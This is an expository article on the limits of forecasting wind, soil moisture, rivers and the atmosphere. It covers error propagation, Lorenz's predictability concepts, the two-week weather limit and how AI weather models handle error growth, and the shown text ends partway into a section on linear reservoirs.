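# What limits a forecast in chaotic and in externally forced systems

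## Where forecast errors come from

Forecasts of natural systems get worse the further ahead they reach. Eventually, a forecast of wind, river flow or soil moisture is no better than the normal value for that place and date. Predictability research examines when and why this happens, and the answer can differ greatly even between neighboring systems.

The skill of surface-wind forecasts in Europe drops sharply after two weeks, as Tian, Le Coz and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model*, and ensembles (sets of parallel forecasts) of the wind at 100 metres are useful for less than about ten days. For water in the top metre of soil, simply repeating today's value can still beat the seasonal average more than two weeks ahead. Otero, Özer and colleagues (2026) tested this no-change forecast over Europe for 2021 and 2022 in *Skillful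 Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting*. At days 16 to 20, its mean absolute error was 0.176 in standardised units, against 0.324 for the seasonal average. The test period includes the 2022 drought, and in a long drought the soil stays far from its average and close to its own recent value, so ordinary years would probably give a narrower gap. Both forecasts were also scored against ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past conditions that blends observations with a model), rather than direct soil measurements.

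Lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes, here twenty days. Climatology is the long-term distribution of a variable for the place and time of year. A common way to estimate its mean is to average each calendar day over thirty years. Climatology already includes the seasons, so predicting that July will be warmer than January adds nothing to it. In *Predictability in a changing climate*, DelSole and Tippett (2017) define a variable as unpredictable from a set of observations when the forecast distribution, given those observations, is the same as the climatological one.

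Skill is the improvement of a forecast over some reference:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the reference}}$$

On the figures above, the no-change soil forecast is 46% better than climatology at days 16 to 20, and still 14% better at days 46 to 50. A forecast's measured skill depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. A neural network that Otero and colleagues trained had an error of 0.158 at days 16 to 20, which is 51% better than climatology but only 10% better than no change.

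### The error in one forecast step

Most forecast models of this sort advance in steps, each starting from the result of the last. Dietze (2017), in *Prediction in ecology*, wrote down the step in a general form for ecological forecasting, and the form fits a river or the atmosphere equally well. Slightly simplified, it is

$$Y_{t+1} = M(Y_t, X_t, \theta) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the state, the variables the model carries forward in time, such as soil moisture or wind. The initial condition is the estimate of the state from which a forecast starts. The forcing $X_t$ is input that drives the system from outside and that the system does not determine, such as rainfall over a catchment. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers such as a soil's drainage rate. The process error $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the true change that the model $M$ would miss even with every input correct. It is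 separate from measurement error, which concerns the instruments. *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step for a single-species population, a forest and a land-surface model.

A real forecast has to run $M$ on estimates of the state, the forcing and the parameters. Subtract the true new state from the forecast one, approximate $M$ by a straight line near the true values, and the error $e$ in the state obeys

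$$e_{t+1} \approx a\,e_t + b\,\delta X_t + c\,\delta\theta - \varepsilon_t$$

where $\delta X_t$ and $\delta\theta$ are the errors in the forcing and the parameters. The sensitivities $a = \partial M/\partial Y$, $b = \partial M/\partial X$ and $c = \partial M/\partial\theta$ give the change in the new state per unit change in each input; process error enters with a factor of one. (With many state variables, $a$, $b$ and $c$ become matrices.) Suppose a soil loses 5% of its stored water each day and gains whatever rain falls, so that $a = 0.95$ and $b = 1$. If the forecast starts 10 mm too wet and the rain forecast is 4 mm too high, then the next day the model is 9.5 + 4 = 13.5 mm too wet.

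Dietze works with variances, since a forecaster knows the likely size of an error and not its sign:

$$\mathrm{Var}[e_{t+1}] \approx a^2\,\mathrm{Var}[e_t] + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\delta X_t] + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\delta\theta] + \mathrm{Var}[\varepsilon_t]$$

How much an input adds to forecast error depends on the product of its uncertainty and the system's sensitivity to it, so a poorly known input adds little error if the system barely responds to it. Dietze also divides the parameter term in two, because more data reduce the uncertainty about a parameter's average value but not the real variation in the parameter from site to site or year to year.

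The state error differs from the others in that it feeds back into itself at every step. If $|a|$ is above one, an error in the initial condition grows exponentially, and if $|a|$ is below one it shrinks. Dietze adds that the other terms respond only linearly through time, which is a little too simple. With constant sensitivities, $n$ steps give

$$e_n \approx a^n e_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} a^{\,n-1-k}\left(b\,\delta X_k + c\,\delta\theta - \varepsilon_k\right)$$

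so a forcing error, once it has entered the state, also grows or shrinks by the factor $a$ from then on. In a stable system old forcing errors fade while new ones keep arriving.

Forecasting a river from rain requires a forecast of the rain, and the forcing error $\delta X$ usually grows with lead time, quickly for weather and hardly at all for things like topography or soil type. The variable that best explains past records can therefore be the wrong one to forecast with. According to Dietze, using it improves the forecast only if the reduction in process error outweighs the extra uncertainty in its future values multiplied by the squared sensitivity.

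The variance equation leaves out covariances between the terms, which are not always small. For example, the starting value for soil moisture often comes from running the model on past weather, so a wrong drainage parameter causes errors in both the initial condition and the forecast. The equation also leaves out any constant offset, because a constant has no variance. This offset can be large. In the comparison by Otero and colleagues, the raw soil-moisture forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a mean error of 0.084 cubic metres of water per cubic metre of soil over days 1 to 45, compared with 0.036 for climatology, mainly because of a systematic wet bias of about 0.05 relative to ERA5. Statistical correction reduced the error to 0.020.

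Dietze estimated the terms for one forest in northern Michigan. A simple linear model forecast half-hourly net ecosystem exchange, the net flow of carbon between the forest and the air. The model was fitted to 16 days of tower measurements and predicted each value from the previous one, the air temperature and the sunlight available for photosynthesis. It then ran for another 16 days on a 21-member weather forecast. Dietze estimated each error source's share from the variance equation, and again by simulation, switching the sources on one after another and recording how much the spread of the forecasts changed.

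| Share of forecast variance (%) | Initial state | Forcing | Parameters | Process error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hourly flux, variance equation | 2.9 | 11.5 | 4.2 | 81.4 |
| Half-hourly flux, simulation | 0.3 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 72.6 |
| Cumulative flux, simulation | 0.03 | 39.4 | 56.6 | 4.0 |

The initial condition hardly matters because $a$ was about 0.8 per half hour in the fitted model, so a starting error falls to roughly a tenth of its size within five hours. The weather's share rises through the 16 days. The sources of error also depend on which quantity is forecast, even within one system. The last row is for the same forest, model and weather forecast, but process error nearly drops out for accumulated carbon. Much of that error is random and averages away, while a wrong parameter shifts every half-hourly prediction in the same direction.

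These shares come from a very simple model. Dietze points out that adding slow state variables such as biomass or soil carbon would make the initial state matter more over longer periods, and that adding more weather inputs would move some of the process error into the forcing and parameter terms.

### What counts as forcing

Rain is forcing in a river model. In a weather model it is part of the system, something the model works out from the wind, temperature and humidity it carries forward. The atmosphere is then the driver, the system that produces the forcing, and the river is the response, the system that receives it. Put both into one model and (leaving out parameter and process errors) the error equation splits into two lines:

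$$e^{\text{air}}_{t+1} \approx A\,e^{\text{air}}_t, \qquad e^{\text{river}}_{t+1} \approx a\,e^{\text{river}}_t + b\,e^{\text{air}}_t$$

When the boundary of the system is redrawn to include the atmosphere, the forcing error becomes an error in the state of the atmosphere, which reaches the river through $b$. So "the rain forecast was wrong" and "the initial condition of the atmosphere was wrong" can both be true descriptions of the same failed river forecast. Calling a process forced means that, within a stated boundary, its variation comes mainly from its forcing and not from its own instability.

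The line for the air omits the river's error because it assumes that the air affects the river but not the reverse, which is an approximation. Sea-surface temperature is the standard difficult case. In *Climatic Predictability*, Edward Lorenz (1975) treated it both as a slowly changing part of the system, which influences the weather and responds to it, and as a prescribed pattern, with the atmosphere's influence on it left out. DelSole and Tippett call such one-way forcing unphysical and doubt how far results from it apply to an atmosphere and ocean that affect each other.

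### Lorenz's two kinds of predictability

Lorenz's paper also introduced the distinction between predictions of the first and second kind, which later authors often cite and sometimes get wrong. The paper came out of a 1974 conference on climate modelling in Stockholm and dealt with climate, which Lorenz defined as the statistics of atmospheric states over a long but finite span of time. A prediction of the first kind describes how those statistics will change as the span moves forward, for example whether next winter will be colder than normal.

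Lorenz's example of a prediction of the second kind was the effect on the climate of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An estimate of that effect is a prediction of the first kind only if it comes with a prediction that the doubling will happen. Lorenz wrote that predictions of the second kind are "not directly concerned with the chronological order in which atmospheric states occur". DelSole and Tippett say that he gave no more explicit definition, but they find his meaning reasonably clear from context. They give the current names for the two kinds as initial-value predictability and forced, or boundary-value, predictability. In their terms, initial-value predictability is the difference between a forecast and the climatology for the same date, and forced predictability is a change in the climatology itself.

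Hydrologists adopted this distinction. The National Research Council's *Predictability Science* (2002) ties the first kind of predictability to information in the initial conditions and the second to information in the boundary conditions, such as ocean temperatures that affect regional rainfall. It adds a third kind to cover how small-scale features of terrain and soil interact, so that a large catchment does not behave like a scaled-up small one. In the error equation, these interactions would appear as process error, or as parameters that hold at one scale but not another.

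Some later papers give "predictability of the second kind" a different meaning. Mu, Duan and Tang (2017), in *The predictability of atmospheric and oceanic motions*, and Li, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Backward Nonlinear Local Lyapunov Exponent Method*, say that Lorenz's 1975 paper defined the first kind by initial errors and the second by model errors. Lorenz discusses the weaknesses of climate models at some length, but he does not define the second kind by them. The confusion may come from dynamical-systems theory, where *The predictability problem in systems with an uncertainty in the evolution law* uses "predictability of the second kind" for errors in the equations themselves. The difference matters for rivers, because even a perfect river model would produce a wrong forecast if it were given the wrong rainfall.

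Lorenz noted that a series following a forcing fixed in advance could be highly predictable, however irregular the forcing. In nature, though, an irregular forcing is itself unpredictable at long enough range, and so is whatever depends on it. Running a river model on the rain that actually fell therefore gives a prediction conditional on that rain, similar to Lorenz's predictability of the second kind. A river forecast for next Tuesday also has to predict the rain, so it is affected by errors in the atmosphere's initial state, which limit daily weather forecasts to about two weeks.

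Researchers disagree about how much of this is a fixed property of nature. Mu and colleagues regard predictability as inherent in the system, an upper limit on skill that does not depend on the model or the data. DelSole and Tippett hold that it depends on the observations. Before satellites, for example, many hurricanes over the ocean went unobserved, which made their landfall hard to predict. The error equation fits DelSole and Tippett's view better, because the size of $e_0$ depends on the measurements.

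A forecast's skill horizon is the lead time at which its error exceeds what the user can accept, which may be the error of climatology or much less. What limits a forecast of the wind, the soil or the river is whichever of four errors reaches that size first: the error in the initial state, the forcing, the parameters or the process.

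## How small errors grow in the atmosphere

Error in the initial state is the main limit on a forecast of next week's weather. In the one-step error equation, the factor $a$ multiplies that error at every step, and for the atmosphere $a$ is above one on average. Two nearly identical states therefore drift apart until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season.

### Exponential growth and saturation

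While an error is still small, it grows roughly as

$$E(t) = E_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where $E_0$ is its initial size and $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small differences between states grow (if positive) or shrink (if negative). Strictly, the exponent describes infinitely small errors over an infinitely long time:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{E_0\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{E(t)}{E_0}$$

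A model has as many Lyapunov exponents as it has variables. If its motion is bounded and the largest exponent is positive, the model is chaotic. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (Vannitsem, 2017) reviews calculations for a simplified model of the global atmosphere in permanent winter, with 1,449 variables. It had 102 positive exponents. The largest, $\lambda$, was 0.23 per day, which gives an error doubling time of $\ln 2/\lambda$, or about three days.

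This rate is an average over many weather situations. In a much smaller model with 12 variables, the momentary growth rate ranged from about −1 to 1 per day, so errors sometimes shrank for a while. In the larger model, the rate was nearly always positive. Real forecasts are also more accurate in some weather situations than in others, though according to Vannitsem the variation is smaller than in the 12-variable model.

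Growth has to stop somewhere, because winds and temperatures stay within bounds. An error saturates when the forecast resembles the true weather no more than a randomly chosen state would. At that point the mean squared error of a single forecast is twice the climatological variance, as Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) note in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*. A forecaster who always predicted the climatological mean would have a mean squared error of only one times that variance. A single forecast therefore becomes worse than climatology about halfway to saturation. The simplest equation with both growth and saturation is the logistic equation,

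$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \lambda E\,(1-E)$$

with $E$ now a fraction of the saturation level.

Suppose the doubling time is 2 days and the initial error is 1% of the saturation level. The error has to grow a hundredfold, which takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ doublings, or about 13 days. (This ignores the slowdown near the top. In the logistic equation, the error is at half its saturation level by then.) Halving the initial error to 0.5% adds one doubling and so gains only 2 days. In general the time to saturation is

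$$t_{\text{sat}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{E_{\text{sat}}}{E_0}$$

This goes to infinity as $E_0$ goes to zero, as Brisch and Kantz (2019) point out in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*. A 30-day forecast would need an initial error of about 0.003% of saturation, some 330 times smaller than in the example. No observing network comes close to such an improvement, but exponential error growth sets no absolute limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach.

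Estimates of the doubling time have fallen since the 1960s. Buizza and Leutbecher list 5 days from Charney and colleagues in 1966, 3 days from Smagorinsky in 1969, about 2 days from Lorenz in 1982, and as little as 1.5 days from Simmons and Hollingsworth in 2002. The early models left out the smaller scales of motion, where errors grow faster, and this probably explains part of the fall. The faster growth at smaller scales also raises the possibility that the doubling time has no fixed value and keeps falling as the errors get smaller.

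### Why small eddies could set a finite limit

In a 1969 paper on flows with many scales of motion, Lorenz divided fluid systems into two classes. In the first, a forecaster can make the error at any future time as small as desired by making the initial error small enough. In the second, the future error stays above some minimum unless the initial error is exactly zero. Only systems in the second class have a finite limit on how far ahead they can be predicted, and Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is one of them.

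The argument depends on how fast eddies of different sizes evolve. An eddy's turnover time is roughly the time the air takes to travel once across it. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give the short version of the reasoning, which needs only the energy spectrum $E(k)$, the kinetic energy of the flow at each wavenumber $k$ (a large $k$ means small eddies). The only combination of $k$ and $E(k)$ with the units of time is

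$$\tau(k) \sim \left[k^3 E(k)\right]^{-1/2}$$

For a spectrum of the form $E(k) \propto k^{-p}$, this gives a turnover time $\tau \propto k^{-(3-p)/2}$. Aircraft measurements show $p = 5/3$ at the smaller weather scales, so $\tau \propto k^{-2/3}$ there. Each halving of eddy size then multiplies the turnover time by $2^{-2/3} \approx 0.63$.

Now suppose that the observations capture every eddy down to a certain size and miss everything smaller. The error in the smallest eddies spreads to eddies twice as large in about one turnover time, then to the next size up, and so on until it reaches the largest. If $T$ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, the whole journey takes

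$$T\left(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + 0.63^3 + \dots\right) = \frac{T}{1-0.63} \approx 2.7\,T$$

even if the error starts in infinitely small eddies. Observing eddies half the size adds one more term to the sum, and each term is smaller than the last. Five terms already give $2.4\,T$, so perfect observation of every smaller eddy would add only about $0.3\,T$. With a spectrum of slope −3, all eddies have the same turnover time, every refinement gains a full $T$, and the sum grows without limit.

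Lorenz used a simplified equation for two-dimensional flow rather than simply adding up turnover times. He tracked the energy of the error in 21 bands of eddy size, down to about 38 metres. When the error in a band saturated, he held it constant and let it contribute to the errors in the remaining bands. The gaps between successive saturation times shrank by about the factor above, and the limit for one of his configurations was 16.8 days.

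Lorenz extrapolated from his results for shallower spectra that a slope of −3 would give unlimited predictability. When Leung and colleagues repeated his calculation for that slope, the gaps still shrank, though very slowly (as $k^{-0.05}$). In direct simulations of two-dimensional turbulence with nearly the same slope, saturation times fell faster towards small scales (as $k^{-0.24}$). Both results point to a finite limit even at −3, which the researchers could not fully explain. The atmosphere has a slope near −3 at the scale of large weather systems and −5/3 at smaller scales. The smaller scales determine whether the sum converges, but the figure of $2.7\,T$ assumes a slope of −5/3 at larger scales too. Each halving of scale within the −3 range would add roughly a full turnover time.

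A finite limit also seems to contradict a mathematical proof that, for a two-dimensional fluid with viscosity, solutions depend continuously on the initial state. The error after any given time is then at most some constant times the initial error, so a good enough start should allow a forecast of any length. Leung and colleagues explain that, for spectra shallower than −3, this constant grows exponentially as a model includes finer scales, and stops growing only at scales where viscosity smooths the flow. Weather models are at least seven or eight orders of magnitude too coarse to reach those scales, so the limit is finite in practice.

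Brisch and Kantz express the same idea as a growth rate that depends on the size of the error:

$$\frac{1}{E}\frac{dE}{dt} = a\,E^{-\beta}, \qquad t_{\max} = \frac{E_{\text{tol}}^{\,\beta}}{a\beta}$$

Here $a$ and $\beta$ are positive constants (unrelated to the sensitivity $a$ in the one-step equation), and $E_{\text{tol}}$ is the largest error the user accepts. As the error shrinks its growth rate rises without limit, which amounts to an infinite Lyapunov exponent. To get numbers, they took points from a published graph of error growth in the global model of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. The fit gave $a = 0.1$ per day and $\beta = 0.63$, hence a limit of 15 to 16 days. Putting these values into the equation shows how differently the two kinds of growth reward better observations:

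| Initial error (% of saturation) | Days to saturation, doubling every 2 days | Days to saturation, power-law fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| 0.1 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| 0.01 | 26.6 | 15.8 |

The limit for a perfect start is an extrapolation, since any such fit uses errors of finite size.

### Where "two weeks" came from

Textbooks usually credit the two-week limit to Lorenz's 1969 paper, and so do Leung and colleagues. But Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to Charney and colleagues, who in 1966 found the five-day doubling time in an early global model and extrapolated from it. The 1966 and 1969 papers both led to a figure of about two weeks. Fourteen days is only 2.8 doublings at five days each, so the 1966 figure implies an initial error of about a seventh of the saturation level. Better observations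 would lengthen that limit, whereas Lorenz's limit of 16.8 days was supposed to hold however good the observations became.

Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, also attribute the two-week figure to the 1960s model, and argue that the 1969 calculation never established an upper limit. They could not find a constant factor of $2^{-2/3}$ in Lorenz's table of saturation times. They also object that the sum converges or not depending on how the spectrum is divided. Adding the turnover times at wavenumbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, instead of 1, 2, 4, 8, gives a sum that grows without limit.

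A referee of the preprint argued convincingly that the second objection was wrong. The steps cannot be chosen freely, because turbulence of this kind looks statistically alike at every scale, so an error always takes the same number of local turnover times to spread to eddies larger by a given ratio. It needs about one turnover time to reach eddies twice as large, and much less to reach eddies that are only slightly larger. Counting a full turnover time for each tiny step would overstate the total. The referee added that the same counting, applied to energy, would imply that energy never reaches the smallest eddies, although experiments show that it does.

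The simplicity of the 1969 model is harder to defend, because it has no dissipation and no baroclinic instability, the process by which mid-latitude storms draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. Vonich and Hakim note that Lorenz later acknowledged this. However, Leung and colleagues cite work by Rotunno and Snyder in which the slope of the spectrum affected predictability much more than the type of flow did. That result supports the existence of a finite limit more than it supports the specific value of 16.8 days.

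### Estimates from full weather models

Weather models have since become detailed enough for researchers to look for the limit directly. In an identical-twin experiment, they run the same model twice from almost the same state and record how long the runs take to become unrelated. Because the model is the same, only the initial difference can make the runs diverge.

In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) extended this design to ensembles of ten. They used the 9-kilometre global model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with three start dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. When the initial differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the atmosphere's state, errors in the mid-latitude winds about 5.5 kilometres up saturated after 10 to 12 days. When the differences were a tenth as large,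 the errors saturated after 14 to 15 days.

A tenfold reduction thus gained about three or four days. That alone does not prove much, because exponential growth with a doubling time of 1.5 days would give five. The better evidence for a finite limit is the shape of the growth. The smaller errors grew faster at first, and needed only three to four days to reach the size of today's initial errors. Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth with

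$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\alpha\varepsilon + \beta)(1-\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error variance as a fraction of saturation, $\alpha$ is the growth rate on the scale of large weather systems, and $\beta$ represents error that keeps arriving from small scales such as thunderstorms. If $\beta$ is zero, this is the logistic equation again. If $\beta$ is positive, even an error of zero grows, and it reaches half of saturation after

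$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}\,\ln\!\left(2 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

In the fitted equation, reducing the initial $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-10}$ made almost no difference compared with the tenfold reduction. However, the group ran no ensemble with differences smaller than a tenth to check this, and an equation with a positive $\beta$ always gives a finite limit.

The limit also depends strongly on the size of the weather feature. Errors saturated in less than 3 days at scales below 200 kilometres, in less than 5 days below 400 kilometres and in less than 10 days below 1,000 kilometres. As a check, the group ran one pair of forecasts with an American model on a 3-kilometre grid, fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly. The errors grew at a similar pace, but the runs lasted only ten days, too short to reach the limit.

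Žagar and Szunyogh criticised the study's method in a published comment, partly over model error. Sun and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* that model error has no bearing on the intrinsic limit, which they defined as the limit for a nearly perfect model and a nearly perfect start. They are right by that definition, but the estimate still depends on errors growing as fast in the model as they would in the real atmosphere, and a twin experiment cannot check this. Zhang and colleagues themselves thought that finer models would probably show faster error growth at small scales, which would make their estimate slightly optimistic.

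Other twin experiments gave somewhat longer limits. In 2018 Judt compared two runs of a global model that simulated thunderstorms directly. In 2019 Selz instead used a scheme that represents thunderstorms partly at random. According to Vonich and Hakim's summary of these experiments and a later one by Judt, errors levelled off at 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. The differences from 14 or 15 days are not alarming, because researchers can run only a few cases and error curves flatten gradually.

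*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how errors grow in such models. Tiny errors first grow inside thunderstorms, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds no longer match in two runs that began almost identically. Gravity waves (ripples in the air whose restoring force is buoyancy) then carry the differences away from the storms. The remaining differences grow with the large weather systems until, after about two weeks, even planetary-scale patterns differ. Following Palmer and colleagues, Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" only for this fast spread from small to large scales and the finite limit it places on prediction, not for ordinary chaos, in which errors have a fixed doubling time.

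Today's forecasts are not yet limited by the butterfly effect, because their initial errors are already large enough to grow directly at the scale of weather systems. Selz and colleagues estimated in 2022 that initial errors would have to fall to about 10% of their current size before errors from the small scales dominated. Until then, better observations should keep improving forecasts. Zhang and colleagues estimated that single forecasts, which are useful for about ten days, would gain one day from a 20% cut in the initial error and two days from a 50% cut. Probabilistic forecasts stay useful for longer, and Buizza and Leutbecher measured a range of 16 to 23 days for ECMWF's ensembles.

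### Thirty-day forecasts with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim studied the limit by searching for a better initial state rather than perturbing a good one. They used GraphCast, a neural network trained on ERA5 reanalysis data for 1979 to 2015. GraphCast predicts the global weather six hours ahead, then uses its own output as the next input.

The search for a better initial state relies on differentiating a neural network's output with respect to its input. It starts from the ERA5 state for a given time, runs a forecast and compares every step with the ERA5 data for the following days. The gradient of the total error then gives the direction in which to adjust the initial state to improve the forecast. After many adjustments to fit the first two days, the search extends the fit three days at a time.

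The researchers did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, fitting 14 days of weather each time. Ten days into the forecast, the mean squared error was 86% lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted ERA5 state, and at least 77% lower in every case. For 61 of the start times they fitted 32 days, using more precise arithmetic. They scored these forecasts by anomaly correlation, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from climatology. Forecasters usually consider a forecast useful when this correlation is above 0.6. The correlation for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern, stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5. Some statistically detectable skill remained until day 33.

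Nobody could have made these forecasts, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge, because finding the initial states required the weather of the following weeks. They claim only that such states exist, and they define the limit as the lead time beyond which adjusting the initial state no longer improves the forecast. This limit differs from the time at which two nearly identical states become unrelated, and it can be much longer, because an initial state fitted to later weather contains information about that weather. On GraphCast's one-degree grid, the search could adjust roughly ten million values, but that was only 1.6% of the number it had to match over 32 days.

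GraphCast is itself chaotic, so the initial state must be very precise. When the researchers started pairs of GraphCast runs from slightly different states, the difference doubled about once a day from day 3 on. At that rate an error grows more than a hundred-million-fold in 27 days, so 32-bit arithmetic was too coarse for fitting the initial state to much more than 14 days of weather. A forecaster would have to know the right initial state almost as precisely, but without the later weather to fit it to.

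The adjustments also partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults. To test this, the researchers gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a neural network with a different design. Its error at day four fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some individual forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather was at a slight disadvantage because it takes in only one of the two adjusted time levels, has no input for vertical wind and needed the states interpolated to a finer grid. Even so, more of the benefit should have carried over if the adjustments had only corrected errors in ERA5. The test is also not fully independent. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that AI weather models of different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways.

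The result is still hard to dismiss as a numerical artifact. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and on average they strengthened the tropical overturning circulation, which other studies suggest is too weak in ERA5. Twelve cases using a different reanalysis gave similar results. Vonich and Hakim suggest that rapid error growth at small scales may affect the large scales only weakly, so that large-scale weather could be predictable for more than 30 days. However, a one-degree grid, with points about 110 kilometres apart at the equator, is too coarse to represent thunderstorms. GraphCast can follow the real large-scale weather for four weeks from a starting state chosen in hindsight, but this experiment does not show whether unobserved thunderstorms would spoil a forecast made without hindsight.

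### Very small errors in AI weather models

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that tiny initial differences grew only slowly in the AI model Pangu-Weather, as if the atmosphere had no intrinsic limit to its predictability. This makes Pangu-Weather unsuitable for studying that limit, although AI models need so much less computing than conventional ones that they would otherwise be ideal.

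In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They started five-member ensembles on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, and shrank the initial differences to a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. For comparison, they ran ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model, on grids from 80 down to 2.5 kilometres. In some of the AI models, the differences showed no fast early growth. In others they did, but only because of numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when the same model ran on a different type of processor. The models' size and design made little difference, so Selz and Craig suspected that the training data was the cause.

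Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*: the training data leave out the small, fast motions. They tested this on a toy system by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained twelve neural networks of identical design to predict the system forwards or backwards in time, using data that varied in completeness. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals did reproduce it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The largest Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about eight times smaller in the network trained on the coarsest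 data than in the true system.

The proposed reason is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small scales on the large ones but doesn't simulate the small scales themselves, so their errors don't grow. This would also explain why such networks can "forecast" the past. Forecasts from one network trained on ERA5 kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.1 days forwards and 6.5 days backwards. Models based on physical equations fail almost at once when run backwards, because friction and diffusion in reverse amplify every small error.

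Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Pangu-Weather for a test on real weather data, because it consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Normally the 24-hour network covers most of the forecast period and the others fill in the remaining hours, but they ran each network on its own. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and the forecast's correlation stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, they grew rapidly from small scales to large, and useful skill ended after 2.0 days.

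The drop in skill may simply come from taking more steps. A two-day forecast takes 48 one-hour steps but only two 24-hour steps, and each step adds some process error, which then grows with the rest. The experiment cannot separate this from the effect of finer training data. The researchers also do not claim that the 1-hour network reproduces the real butterfly effect. Unlike errors in physics-based models, its errors did not grow fastest where it was raining, and at the smallest scales they became larger than ERA5's own variations would allow. The toy system provides cleaner evidence because the network design stayed the same while the data changed, but it is very different from the atmosphere.

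*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, September 2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with four probabilistic AI models, which learn to produce a realistic spread of forecasts. The comparison used 50 five-day forecasts per model, all starting from the same date in June 2021. In every model, the differences between forecasts shifted towards larger scales with time, as they should, and grew at a realistic rate at large scales. The researchers conclude that the AI models still lack the rapid early growth at small scales.

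That conclusion depends mostly on one model. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the four AI ensembles, like ECMWF's ensemble, started with differences already near saturation, so those differences could not grow rapidly. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physical equations and neural networks, started well below saturation, and it did not show the expected growth. The reason may be its coarse grid, with points about 1.4 degrees apart.

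Slow error growth in an AI model is poor evidence that the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz thought, because the model's training data may not include the motions that would make errors grow quickly. The evidence for a limit near two weeks comes from the energy spectrum and from physics-based models. That evidence is indirect, because nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from almost the same state to see how long the two versions stay alike.

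## How a forced system forgets errors in its initial state

In soils, snowpacks and rivers, the factor $a$ in the one-step error equation is usually below one. If two copies of such a system start with different amounts of water but then receive the same weather, their states converge, even if the initial difference is large. Researchers say that such a system forgets its initial state.

### The linear reservoir

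The simplest model of a water store is the linear reservoir,

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P - \frac{S}{k}$$

where $S$ is the stored water in millimetres, $P$ is the rain in millimetres per day and $k$ is the memory time in days. Outflow is proportional to storage, so a store with twice as much water loses it twice as fast. Under steady rain the storage settles at $kP$, where outflow equals rain. With $k = 30$ days and 3 mm of rain a day, that is 90 mm.

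Now run two copies, $S_1$ and $S_2$, with the same rain and subtract one equation from the other:

$$\frac{d(S_1-S_2)}{dt} = -\frac{S_1-S_2}{k}, \qquad S_1(t)-S_2(t) = \left[S_1(0)-S_2(0)\right]e^{-t/k}$$

The rain cancels out of the difference, which therefore shrinks at the same rate in wet and dry months. With $k = 30$ days, an error of 20 mm falls to 10 mm after 21 days and to 2 mm after 69 days. The soil that lost 5% of its water each day has a memory time of about 19 days.

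An initial error $E_0$ falls to a tolerable size $E_{\text{tol}}$ after

$$t = k\,\ln\frac{E_0}{E_{\text{tol}}}$$

The formula for the atmosphere contains a similar logarithm, but it gives the time until the error ruins the forecast, whereas this one gives the time until the error stops mattering. The error in this reservoir would eventually stop mattering anyway, and halving it at the start makes that happen 21 days sooner.

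A store that starts 20 mm too wet releases 20 mm too much water in total, with the excess starting at 0.67 mm a day. If the outflow feeds a river, the river forecast is too high for several weeks while the error in the store fades.

The full solution separates the starting value from the rain:

$$S(t) = S(0)\,e^{-t/k} + \int_0^t e^{-(t-s)/k}\,P(s)\,ds$$

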